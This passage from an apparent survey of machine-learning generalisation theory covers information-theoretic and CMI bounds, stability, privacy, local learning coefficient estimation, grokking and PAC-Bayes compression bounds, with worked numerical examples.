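For a normal mean with unit noise and a flat prior, D is normal with mean K and variance 2K. The condition therefore holds with c = 2 for every t. At n = 1000, in thousandths of a nat:

| Bound on the gap | Value |
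|---|---|
| Individual samples, ordinary square root | 15.8 |
| Whole training set, using D | 1.18 |
| Individual samples, using D | 1.00 |
| Actual gap | 1.00 |

Aminian and colleagues use the same problem to show that the ordinary individual-sample bound has the wrong rate. Replacing the loss with D makes that bound tight to leading order. The new bound requires an assumption about the data distribution, and its limit on the gap can be small only when the excess loss E[K(W)] is small.

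### Deterministic learners

If a learner computes its weights W deterministically from the training set S, and the marginal distribution P_W is continuous, then I(W;S) is infinite. Each training set gives a single point, which has zero probability under P_W, so the KL divergence from P_W of the distribution of W given S is infinite. The sample mean of normal data is an example.

For a Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature β, in a regular model that contains the truth, I(W;S) is about (d/2) log(1 + β) for large n, and the symmetrised information is about dβ. As β grows, the posterior narrows to the maximum likelihood estimate and both information measures grow without limit. The generalisation gap stays near d/n because the exact formula divides the symmetrised information by β, but the square-root bound lacks this division and becomes infinite.

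Rounding the weights makes the information finite. For weights in a d-dimensional ball of radius B, Xu and Raginsky round to a grid of spacing about 1/√n and bound the gap of the rounded model by

√((2σ²d/n) log(2B√(dn))).

With B = 1, σ = ½ and 10,000 samples, this is 0.057 for d = 10 but 2.2 for d = 10,000.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) start from a set T of n pairs of samples. A fair coin flip U_i decides which member of pair i goes into the training set. The paired-sample priors of Grünwald and colleagues are built on the same construction. The supersample conditional mutual information (CMI), I(W;U|T), measures how well someone who has all 2n samples could use the weights W to work out which ones the learner saw. It is at most n log 2, because U consists of n coin flips.

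Let V be the average squared difference between the losses of the two members of a pair. If U were independent of W, each loss difference would count towards the gap with a random sign, and the change of measure gives

|expected gap| ≤ √(2 E[V] I(W;U|T)/n).

For losses between 0 and 1, V is at most 1, which gives Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound √(2I(W;U|T)/n). The Gibbs posterior's gap again has an exact formula. Aminian and colleagues prove that it equals twice the symmetrised version of I(W;U|T), divided by βn. For the Bayes posterior, the symmetrised information about U therefore tends to ν.

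A bound can be finite but still useless, as when the sample mean of continuous data is the output. It usually identifies every coin flip, so the information reaches n log 2 and the bound is 1.18. One remedy is to ignore the parts of W that do not affect the loss. The proof depends on W only through the losses on the 2n samples, so those losses can replace the weights. The result, called evaluated CMI, is never larger than the original CMI. Harutyunyan and colleagues similarly use the model's predictions, so their bound applies to black-box learners.

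The argument also works pair by pair. Let Δ_i be the loss on one member of pair i minus the loss on the other, in an order fixed before the coin flip. For losses between 0 and 1,

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2 I(Δ_i;U_i)).

Under 0–1 loss, Δ_i takes only three values, so one can estimate the information from repeated training runs.

Suppose a classifier fits its training data perfectly and has test error q. The two losses in a pair then differ with probability q. When they differ, the misclassified member must be the unseen one, and when they are equal, Δ_i carries no information about U_i. Hence I(Δ_i;U_i) = q log 2, so the test error is exactly the information divided by log 2, and no inequality is needed. If the CIFAR-10 runs were typical, the information would be 0.099 nats per pair for true labels and 0.625 for random ones. The square-root bounds would be 0.44 and 1.12, while the actual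 gaps were 0.14 and 0.90.

Like average replace-one stability, this version distinguishes the two networks only by restating the test error.

Leave-one-out versions need only one extra sample, so T contains n + 1 samples and U is the index of the one the learner does not see. The information I(W;U|T) is at most log(n + 1), and for losses between 0 and 1 the gap is at most (1 + 1/n)√(I(W;U|T)/2). This bound does not divide the information by n, so it approaches zero only if the information does.

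When a classifier with no training errors misclassifies the omitted sample, its losses identify that sample's index, U. Otherwise, at most log(n + 1) nats of uncertainty about U remain. The test error is therefore at most the mutual information between the losses and U, divided by log(n + 1).

### Counterexamples in convex optimisation

In stochastic convex optimisation, the loss is convex in the weights, its gradients are bounded, and the weights lie in a ball. The stability analysis of SGD then gives an excess loss of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of parameters. Information bounds on the weights cannot always reproduce this result.

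A linear loss shows the difficulty. Let ℓ(w, z) = −w·z, where w has length at most 1 and z has d coordinates, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. Every w has an expected loss of zero. The weights with the lowest training loss point in the direction of the sample average, and their generalisation gap is about 1/√n.

With 1,000 samples and 100,000 coordinates, the gap is about 0.032. The learned weights have a loss of about −0.032 on each training sample, while their loss on a fresh sample is typically within 0.003 of zero. One can therefore identify almost every training sample from the weights, and I(W;U|T) is close to its maximum of 693 nats. Since this loss ranges from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, the standard bound doubles to 2.35. Using only the losses or loss differences does not tighten the bound, because the sign of Δ_i reveals U_i. Mutual information is high when one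 can reliably tell the two samples in each pair apart, even if their losses are almost equal.

This example concerns one learner. Setting w = 0 would give the same expected loss with no information at all. Three papers prove stronger results:

- Haghifam and colleagues (2023) show that bounds based on I(W;S), supersample CMI or PAC-Bayes cannot establish the optimal rate for gradient descent in this setting. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights for the purpose of the analysis does not solve the problem.

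- Livni (2023) shows that the difficulty is not specific to gradient descent. Any learner with a small enough expected loss must have an I(W;S) that grows with the dimension on some distribution.

- Attias and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for supersample CMI. A learner that reaches excess loss ε must have information of order at least 1/ε² on some distribution, or 1/ε if the loss is strongly convex.

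The best achievable ε is of order 1/√n in general and 1/n under strong convexity. In both cases an optimal learner must therefore have information of order n about its training data, so the standard bound does not shrink as n grows. The hard distributions give the coordinates small unknown biases. An accurate learner has to estimate many of these biases at once from the training samples alone, so its weights become correlated with those samples. Attias and colleagues also construct an adversary that correctly identifies a substantial fraction of the training set.

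These results rule out proofs that rely only on the information in the exact weights and the range of the loss, but not proofs that first discard fine detail. Adding independent normal noise of variance 1 to every weight in the linear example leaves the expected gap unchanged, because the noise averages out of a linear loss. The information about U falls to at most ½ nat, because the original weights have length at most 1. The noise also raises E[V] to about 2, and the bound becomes √(2/n), which does not depend on the dimension. This gives 0.045, compared with an actual gap of 0.032.

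With a curved loss, the noise no longer averages out, so this remedy does not extend to every convex problem. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) projects the weights onto a random lower-dimensional space and then rounds them. The resulting bounds are of order 1/√n on the problem instances from Livni and from Attias and colleagues.

The paper also shows that every learner has an auxiliary counterpart that does not memorise its data and has a comparable generalisation gap. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern the weights of an accurate learner. So those weights can reveal most of the training set through detail that contributes almost nothing to the gap.

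## All the measures computed on one example

For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, nearly every measure in the earlier sections has a closed form. Take n = 1000 samples from N(μ, I), the normal distribution with mean μ and identity covariance, in d = 10 dimensions. The model is N(w, I), the prior on w is flat, and the loss is the log loss,

ℓ(w, z) = ½‖z − w‖² + 5 log 2π.

The posterior is N(Z̄, I/n), where Z̄ is the sample mean. The learned solution W is one draw from it, so W differs from μ by the sum of two independent errors, one from the data and one from the draw. Each error has variance 1/n in every coordinate.

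### The calculations

**Coefficients.** The excess loss of w is ½‖w − μ‖². The parameters with excess loss at most ε therefore fill a ball with volume proportional to ε⁵, so λ = 5. The posterior variance of sample i's log likelihood is ‖Z_i − Z̄‖²/n + d/(2n²). Half the expected sum of these variances over the samples is 4.9975 here and tends to ν = 5 as n grows.

**Adding a sample.** The Bayes prediction is N(Z̄, (1 + 1/n)I), and the KL divergence from the true distribution to it is

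½[(d + ‖Z̄ − μ‖²)/(1 + 1/n) − d + d log(1 + 1/n)].

Since ‖Z̄ − μ‖² averages d/n, everything but the logarithm cancels, and the expected Bayes generalisation error is 5 log(1 + 1/n), or 0.0050. A new sample z shifts the posterior's centre by (z − Z̄)/(n + 1) and narrows the posterior slightly. The expected movement is also 5 log(1 + 1/n), by the same cancellation.

**Swapping a sample.** Ignoring the constant term in the loss, the average loss of W is d/2 on its training samples and d/2 + d/n on new ones, so the gap is d/n = 0.0100. Average replace-one stability is the difference between the same two losses, so it is also 0.0100. Replacing Z_i with Z_i′ moves the posterior's centre by (Z_i′ − Z_i)/n, and the expected KL divergence between the old and new posteriors is also d/n.

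*On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016) proves that, for any Bayes posterior under log loss, replacing k samples produces exactly k times the expected divergence of replacing one. Replacing all 1,000 samples therefore gives an expected divergence of 10 nats.

**Information.** Over all training sets, W follows N(μ, 2I/n), which has twice the posterior's variance, so I(W;S) = 5 log 2 = 3.47 nats. The divergence in the opposite direction is 10 − 5 log 2 = 6.53, so the symmetrised information is 10, and dividing it by n gives the gap. Aminian and colleagues show that this total depends only on the covariance of the data. If each coordinate were +1 or −1 with equal probability, I(W;S) could be lower than 3.47, but the opposite divergence would be higher by the same amount.

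**Priors.** The expected divergence of the full posterior from the posterior on k samples is 5 log(n/k), which is 11.51 for k = 100 and 0.53 for k = 900. For k = 500 it happens to equal I(W;S), because the posterior on half the data has the same variance as the oracle prior, 2/n, and its centre is on average as far from Z̄ as μ is.

Under a flat prior the parameter information is infinite. With a standard normal prior it is 5 log(1 + n) = 34.5 nats.

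**Uniform stability** is infinite because the data are unbounded. If all training and test points had to lie within distance 10 of a known centre, it would be 0.40, still 40 times the average stability. Such a limit would hardly affect typical data, because a sample from N(μ, I) lies farther than 10 from μ with probability below 10⁻¹⁶.

| Measure | What changes | Average or worst case | Value | Which error it describes |
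|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient λ | Free energy, as n grows | Average, large n | 5 | Excess loss of the Bayes prediction |
| Singular fluctuation ν | Log likelihood of training samples, across the posterior | Average, large n | 5 | Gap |
| Bayes generalisation error | Free energy, one sample added | Average | 0.0050 | Excess loss of the Bayes prediction |
| Posterior movement | Posterior, one sample added | Average | 0.0050 | Part of the loss on the next sample |
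| Gap of a posterior draw | Loss, from training to new data | Average | 0.0100 | Gap |
| Replace-one stability | Loss on one training sample, when swapped | Average | 0.0100 | Gap, exactly |
| KL after one swap | Posterior, one sample swapped | Average | 0.0100 | Gap, exactly |
| I(W;S) | Posterior, against its average over training sets | Average | 3.47 nats | Gap, as an upper bound |
| Symmetrised information | The same, in both directions | Average | 10 nats | Gap, exactly, after division by n |
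| KL to the posterior on half the data | Posterior, 500 samples added | Average | 3.47 nats | Expected loss, in a PAC-Bayes bound |
| Parameter information, standard normal prior | Posterior, from no data to 1,000 samples | Average, including over μ | 34.5 nats | Sum of excess losses over 1,000 predictions |
| Uniform stability | Loss at any point, any sample swapped | Worst case | Infinite | Gap, as an upper bound |

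### The square-root bound

The standard information bound does not apply here because the loss is not sub-Gaussian. At w = μ, the loss is half a chi-squared variable with ten degrees of freedom, plus a constant. Its variance is 5, which rules out a sub-Gaussian constant of 1, and its upper tail is too heavy for any larger constant. If the loss were sub-Gaussian with constant 1, the bound would be √(2 × 3.47/1000) = 0.083, about eight times the gap.

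Aminian and colleagues point out that an upper bound on the gap needs only the lower tail of the loss. In this example, that tail is sub-Gaussian with σ² ≈ 5.02 when W and Z are independent, so the individual-sample bound gives 0.158, which is valid but 16 times the gap. Subtracting the loss at the true mean before applying the bound for the whole training set gives 0.0118.

If the algorithm returned Z̄ instead of a posterior draw, the gap would stay at 0.0100 and the excess loss would halve to 0.0050, but I(W;S) would be infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou also mention this case in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020).

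### Which equalities are general

For any algorithm, the expected generalisation gap equals the average replace-one stability. For a Bayes posterior under log loss, it also equals the expected KL divergence between the posteriors before and after one training example is replaced, and the symmetrised mutual information between the parameters and the training data, divided by n. These equalities hold even if the model is singular or wrong.

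The equality between Bayes generalisation error and movement normally holds only on average over true parameters drawn from the prior. Here it holds for each μ separately, because the prior is flat and shifting μ shifts everything else with it, so the error and the movement are the same for every μ.

Two changes to the example make the entries differ. In the first, the true noise variance is 4 but the model still assumes 1, so the model is regular but wrong. In the second, the true mean is zero and each coordinate of the model's mean is the cube of a weight, with a flat prior on the weights. This model is singular and contains the truth, and each coordinate behaves like the earlier w³x model.

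| Quantity | Original example | Real noise variance 4 | Singular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| ν | 5 | 20 | 2.78 |
| Bayes excess loss | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| Posterior movement | 0.0050 | 0.0200 | 0.0028 |
| Gap, average stability, KL after one swap | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0056 |
| Symmetrised information | 10 | 40 | 5.6 |
| I(W;S) | 3.47 | 8.05 | 2.2 |
| KL to the posterior on half the data | 3.47 | 10.97 | 1.7 |

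The value 2.2 comes from numerical integration. The gap, average stability and symmetrised information follow ν in every column, while the Bayes excess loss follows λ. I(W;S) and the divergence from the half-data posterior no longer agree in either variant, and their order reverses. Some singular models would not show the difference between λ and ν, such as the abx model, where both are ½.

### From one measure to another

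The measures also bound one another, mostly in one direction. Each arrow in the chart points from the stronger property to the one it implies.

```
differential privacy --(a)--> uniform stability
        |                           |
       (b)                         (c)
        v                           v
     I(W;S) ---------(d)---> average stability = expected gap
      ^   ^
     (e) (f)
      |   |
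      |   average KL after one swap
      |
      average KL to a fixed prior
```

| Arrow | Bound | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | γ ≤ B(e^ε − 1) | Loss between 0 and B | Loss unbounded, ε infinite |
| b | I(W;S) ≤ nε²/2 | Independent samples | ε infinite |
| c | Average stability ≤ γ | None | 0.0100 against infinity |
| d | Gap ≤ √(2σ²I(W;S)/n) | Independent samples, sub-Gaussian loss | Condition fails |
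| e | I(W;S) ≤ expected KL to the prior | Prior does not depend on the training set | 3.47 against 29.5, for a standard normal prior and μ = 0 |
| f | I(W;S) ≤ sum of the expected KLs over all n swaps | Independent samples | 3.47 against 10 |

*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) proves arrow a and gives a counterexample to its converse. A simple case is a learner that copies a training sample into a weight the model never uses. The copy leaves the loss and its stability unchanged but destroys privacy. It can also make I(W;S) infinite, so there is no arrow from uniform stability to information about the weights.

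Many private algorithms satisfy only (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the probability bound. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives arrow a for this version with the bound B(e^ε − 1 + δ), and notes that it is meaningful only for ε up to log(2 − δ), about 0.69. For pure privacy (δ = 0), applying the definition to both an event and its complement improves the bound to B(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which never exceeds B.

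Wang and colleagues describe two conditions weaker than differential privacy. KL-privacy averages the log ratio over the learned weights but keeps the worst case over data sets, and on-average KL-privacy averages over the data as well. If the data lay within distance 10 of a known centre, the posterior draw would have a worst-case KL divergence of 0.2 nats and an average of at most about 0.0100 nats. Its ε would still be infinite, because the log density ratio of two normal distributions with different centres is unbounded in w.

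Arrow e lets us bound the information without knowing the oracle prior. *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data* (2020) uses it this way, choosing a convenient prior and bounding the divergence from it for every data set. The arrow fails if the prior comes from part of the training set. With a prior from the first k = 900 samples, the expected divergence is 0.53 nats, which is less than I(W;S) = 3.47 nats. This divergence still bounds the information about the data once those 900 samples are known, which is 5 log 1.1 = 0.48 nats.

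*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) proves a version of arrow f that leaves out a sample instead of swapping it. Arrows f and d are unnecessary for a Bayes posterior under log loss, because its average KL after one swap equals the gap.

Some published equivalences between stability definitions look stronger than the relationships in this chart because they concern which classes can be learned, not how one algorithm behaves. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, call two definitions weakly equivalent if every class of classifiers that has an accurate learner satisfying one also has an accurate learner, possibly a different one, satisfying the other. In this sense, pure differential privacy is equivalent to the KL divergence from a fixed prior growing more slowly than n. If the prior may depend on the data distribution, as the oracle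 prior does, the equivalent condition is (ε, δ)-privacy.

The normal example shows why little follows from this about a given algorithm. For any fixed μ, the posterior's expected divergence from a standard normal prior grows only as 5 log n, yet the posterior draw is not private. Privacy would require a different estimator, such as one that clips distant samples and adds another kind of noise. *Stability is Stable* (2023) constructs general conversions between differential privacy and several other stability notions, but they can raise the number of samples needed almost quadratically, for example from 1,000 to on the order of a million.

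## What holds for neural networks trained by gradient descent

Ordinary training returns one set of weights. Most of the results so far concern a distribution over weights, so applying them to a trained network requires a substitute for the posterior. Researchers who estimate learning coefficients sample weights from a neighbourhood of the trained ones. PAC-Bayes bounds for networks usually apply to a copy of the trained network with noise added to its weights, or to a compressed copy. Information bounds rely on noise in the training algorithm, and for ordinary SGD this noise is added only in the analysis. The definition of stability doesn't require a distribution over weights, but measuring stability requires retraining on different data.

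### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the volume exponent λ of the region around a parameter w* that should be a local minimum of the expected loss. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the optimal parameters. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the idea as treating neighbourhoods along the training path as internal models of a Bayesian model.

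Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator in 2023, and Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested it on larger networks. It works as follows:

1. Record the training loss L_n(w*) at the trained weights.
2. Define a local posterior proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n. The second term is a tether that keeps w near w*.
3. Starting from w*, repeat the update w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise. Here L_B is the loss on a small random batch, and the noise is normal with variance ε in every weight. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
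4. Discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and multiply the rise above L_n(w*) by nβ.

Furman and Lau print the last factor as 1/β times the rise in total loss. The multiplier has to be β, because with 1/β a quadratic loss would not give d/2.

The method works because the average rise depends on how the loss rises, not on how steeply. Without a tether, each direction adds to the estimate what it adds to λ: ½ if the loss grows as u², ¼ if it grows as u⁴, and nothing if it is flat. The tether blurs this count. For a quadratic direction with curvature μ, the contribution is

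½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ),

which is close to ½ only if μ is well above γ/(nβ). The estimate therefore depends on β and γ, while the LLC itself does not.

### Errors of the sampler

Watanabe proved that the estimate becomes unbiased as n grows if the samples are exact and come from a bounded neighbourhood. Langevin sampling has no such guarantee here. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for N above 1 the gradient grows too fast for these proofs to apply, and chains can diverge.

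The evidence for the estimator is therefore experimental. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Furman and Lau found that the estimator agreed with a slower sampler that uses full gradients and rejects some proposed steps. In deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, its estimates were close to the exact λ known from algebraic geometry. But they measured the LLC at a random optimal parameter and compared it with the global λ, which is only a lower bound on the LLC.

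Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing weights whose exact LLC they could compute. Plain Langevin sampling was accurate on average only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged. Scaling each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient (RMSProp) worked over a wider range. Plain sampling underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima and was accurate at ordinary ones, while the scaled samplers overestimated it at the ordinary ones.

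That last result is a problem for tracking the LLC through training, because the estimator's bias may change along with the LLC. In a small language model, where no exact value exists, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain sampling could return plausible but wrong numbers without any warning sign. The scaled sampler failed visibly when its steps were too large. Both benchmarks also start at exact minima, and a trained network is rarely at one.

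The tether causes a separate problem in large models. Along a flat direction, the draws have a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.45 at γ = 5. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, the weights are typically around 1/√2048, or 0.02, in size. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports this problem in Pythia-1B, an open language model. The draws moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions when the tether had a standard strength. Once it was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the prior.

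They instead confined the draws to a region where predictions stay the same, and measured all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 training checkpoints on a bracket-matching task. Changes in a component's curvature had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of deleting it, though much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. Their loss, the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, measures how tightly those predictions constrain the weights, whether or not the predictions are right, so these results give little information about test error.

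### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Grokking is useful for testing the LLC because the test error falls while the training loss hardly changes.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo 53. Their main experiment used one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input, 40% of the 2,809 possible sums as training data, and 100 random seeds. Training accuracy saturated almost at once. The LLC, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed. The curves were similar for other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Runs with larger learning rates had lower LLC peaks and less severe grokking.

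The trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), an ordinary measure of curvature, followed the LLC closely until the end of the transition. They diverged only after accuracy had saturated, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace rose. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the LLC for dating the onset of generalisation.

The sampler settings may explain part of the agreement. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 5, a step size of 0.0001, and three chains, each with 100 discarded steps and 600 draws. With about 1,120 training samples, the theoretical β would give nβ = 160. A quadratic direction with curvature 1/6 should contribute 0.25 to the estimate, but it contributes only about 0.08 in a chain of this length, assuming one step per draw and ignoring batch noise. In chains this short, weakly curved directions contribute roughly in proportion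 to their curvature, as they do to the trace.

Cullen and colleagues treat the absolute values of their estimates as dependent on the estimator, so they rely on comparisons under fixed settings. Values from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), for example, lists a step size 30 times as large for one of its experiments, with the same γ.

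At a fixed modulus, the final LLC grew in proportion to network width, although networks of every width eventually generalised. A higher LLC therefore did not mean worse generalisation when the architecture changed.

The formulas the paper derives for the LLC do not support its account of grokking as a move from a high-LLC solution to a low-LLC one. For modulus p and K hidden units, the generalising solution should have an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2, which is 80,896 in the main experiment. The memorising solution should have an LLC between 2,783 and 27,136, so the formulas give the generalising solution the higher LLC. However, the two formulas are not really comparable, because the one for the memorising solution holds the first layer fixed.

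The larger number is also impossible under the paper's smoothness assumptions. The complete addition table has 2,809 × 53 = 148,877 output values, and at a smooth solution the LLC cannot exceed half of that, or about 74,439. The formula exceeds this limit because it also counts changes to the network that don't affect its output on any valid pair of inputs. Cullen and colleagues allow for a smaller LLC if the trained network uses fewer distinct units, and with fewer than 344 the formula would give a value below 27,136. The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking therefore comes from the measured curve rather than the algebra.

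### Does Bayesian generalisation explain trained networks?

Supporters of singular learning theory think networks with many parameters generalise because λ is small. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, summarises their view as saying that singular models generalise well and that Bayesian inference finds the most singular one. Furman and Lau add that any method for estimating λ also estimates the Bayes generalisation error.

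Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, replies that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A learner's bias towards certain functions helps only if those functions suit the problems people have. On this view, showing that Bayesian learning favours small learning coefficients leaves open the main question of why the favoured functions match real data.

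Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "generalisation". Practitioners usually mean the test error of one trained network, or its gap from the training error, whereas λ/n describes the excess loss of a prediction averaged over a posterior. If the model can represent the true distribution, every optimal parameter does so exactly, so they all predict equally well whatever their LLC. A lower LLC reduces the error that comes from the posterior's spread around them.

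The puzzling networks are those that fit the training set but do poorly on new data. Their expected loss is above the minimum, so in the asymptotic theory a large enough sample rules them out whatever their LLC. At practical sample sizes, both these networks and those that generalise can reach zero training loss, and the posterior then weights each kind in proportion to its volume. This gives a Bayesian explanation of why one kind might get most of the weight, but it depends on the actual volumes, including the constants, and λ gives only the rate at which a volume shrinks.

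λ therefore has some relevance to practice, but the theorem does not imply that a small LLC explains why a particular trained network generalises. For that explanation to hold, gradient descent would also have to favour roughly the same solutions as the posterior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the relation to stages of learning under SGD conjectural, and Cullen and colleagues stress that they do not derive SGD's dynamics from the theory.

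There are some reasons to expect a similar preference in SGD. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argued that the noise in small batches pushes SGD towards minima with high marginal likelihood. They approximated the strength of this noise as ηn/B, where η is the learning rate, n the number of training examples and B the batch size. With η = 0.1, n = 50,000 and B = 100, the noise strength is 50, and doubling both η and B leaves it unchanged. They predicted that the best batch size would be proportional to ηn, and their experimental results matched. These results show that the noise affects test accuracy, but not that SGD samples from a posterior.

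Larsson proposes a more direct mechanism. He studies Langevin dynamics with a small learning rate, which confines the weights to the set where the training loss is zero. His candidate for the limiting motion moves the weights towards points of lower LLC, or of higher multiplicity when the LLCs are equal. In the abx model with a true function of zero, the zero-loss weights form a cross, and weights that start on one arm drift towards the crossing and stay there. Every point on the cross predicts zero, so the drift does not improve generalisation in this case. In a larger network, weights with zero training loss can give different predictions on new inputs, so the drift could affect generalisation.

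Larsson has not proved that the dynamics converge to this limit. His analysis also requires a smooth (analytic) loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and noise of equal strength in all directions. Ordinary SGD behaves differently in the region he studies. Once every training sample's loss is at its minimum, every batch gradient is zero and SGD stops, while Langevin dynamics keeps moving.

Levine turns the question into an open problem called "Opposing staircases". It concerns deep linear networks trained from small initial weights, where the loss falls in steps as the network learns one component of the target after another. With two layers and suitable initial weights, the learned strength a of a component with true strength s follows

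τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 0.001, a component with s = 1 reaches half its strength at about 3.5τ, and one with s = 0.5 at about 6.2τ. Between the steps the network lingers near saddle points, from which some directions lead downhill. The LLC is undefined there, because the volume of nearby parameters that do at least as well does not shrink to zero.

Levine asks for a suitable replacement, and for a proof or refutation that the replacement rises at each step while the loss falls. A proof would connect the two theories in one solvable model. It would also show solutions moving from simple to complex, the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues found when they measured a fall in LLC late in training.

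### Information bounds from noisy training

For Langevin training, one can bound the algorithmic information I(W;S) by adding up the steps. Suppose that step t subtracts η times a gradient g_t and adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Someone who sees all the intermediate weights learns at least as much about the data as someone who sees only the last ones. The chain rule therefore splits the information into one term per step, and comparing each step with a normal distribution centred on a guess m_t of the gradient gives

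I(W;S) ≤ Σ_t η² E‖g_t − m_t‖² / (2σ²).

The guess may use the earlier weights but not the data.

Guessing that every gradient is zero gives a bound in terms of gradient norms, which is usually poor. With 50,000 samples, 4,000 steps, learning rate η = 0.1, noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01 per weight and gradients of length 1, each step adds 50 nats, for a total of 200,000. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the gap is then 1.41, although the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound is this poor even though the noise is already very strong. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector at each step has length 10, 100 times the length of the gradient step.

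*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) compared a gradient-norm bound of this type with the measured generalisation gap on a simple mixture of normal distributions. The bound was of a larger order of magnitude than the gap. On two image data sets, one of butterflies and one of flowers, gradient norms still correlated well with the generalisation error.

Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, improved the prior's guess by using a subset of the training data to predict the next gradient. Only the prediction error then contributes to the bound. They found that these errors gave terms orders of magnitude smaller than squared gradient norms do.

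The extreme case, where the prior sees every sample except one, shows why this helps. With full-batch gradients, the forecast then misses by only 1/n of the difference between the missing sample's gradient and the average of the others. If that difference has length D, the gap after T steps is at most

ηD√T / (2σn).

With D = 1 and the numbers above, the bound is 0.006 instead of 1.41. It is weaker for small batches. If the prior can depend on which samples are in each batch, it makes an error only when the missing sample appears, but that error is D/B instead of D/n. For B = 100 the bound rises to 0.14. In both cases the bound depends on how much one sample changes a gradient, which stability proofs for SGD also control.

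Ordinary SGD adds no Gaussian noise, and its final weights can carry infinite information about the data. The usual remedy, called virtual noise, is to train as usual and then analyse an imaginary copy of the final weights with the noise that would have accumulated if each training step had added some. The sum above bounds the generalisation gap of the noisy copy, and a second term accounts for the difference in loss between the copy and the real network. This second term is small when the loss is flat around the trained weights.

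Less noise lowers the second term but raises the first. In the same example, σ = 0.01 gives a first term of 1.41 if the guess is zero. By the end of training, the virtual noise has a variance of 0.4 in every weight, so if the Hessian has a trace of 100, the quadratic estimate of the rise in loss is 20. A useful bound therefore needs both a flat minimum and gradients that are easy to forecast.

*On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) measured the two terms in networks trained until the average loss fell below 0.0001. As the batch size increased, the first term fell and the second rose. A smaller learning rate also meant summing over more steps, so the total had no simple relationship with batch size or learning rate. In *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022), a different bound fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, which matches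 the common observation that higher ratios generalise better. This agreement supports using the bound as an indicator of the generalisation gap more than as an estimate of its size.

### Which network a PAC-Bayes bound certifies

The PAC-Bayes bounds of about 3% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10, which used priors learned from part of the data, apply to the average error of networks with fresh random noise added to their weights. The network without the noise probably performs at least as well, but the bounds do not cover it.

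Another approach bounds the error of a single compressed network. If a code fixed in advance describes the network in b bits, a prior can give it probability 2^(−b), and the KL divergence is b log 2. When the compressed network makes no training errors, its error rate is at most (b log 2 + log(1/δ))/n. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% from 50,000 images at 95% confidence, the description must fit into about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1.65 million parameters, so a description with even one bit per parameter would be more than 200 times too long.

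This calculation also separates true labels from random ones. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits on average to describe, because someone with the images could recover the labels from it. The bound is then above 2 and useless. For true labels a short description may exist, but training may not find it, and people may not be able to extract it from the trained weights.

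For language models, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) derives generalisation bounds that depend on the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights. The models are trained on the amount of data that makes the best use of a given computing budget, commonly taken to be 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, describing the weights at four bits per parameter takes 0.14 nats per training token at every scale. The bounds improve with scale because the variance of the loss and the rounding error fall.

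These guarantees apply to the rounded model. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the proof compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. The guarantees therefore cover newly sampled next tokens in contexts from the training data, and extending them to new documents requires a further assumption.

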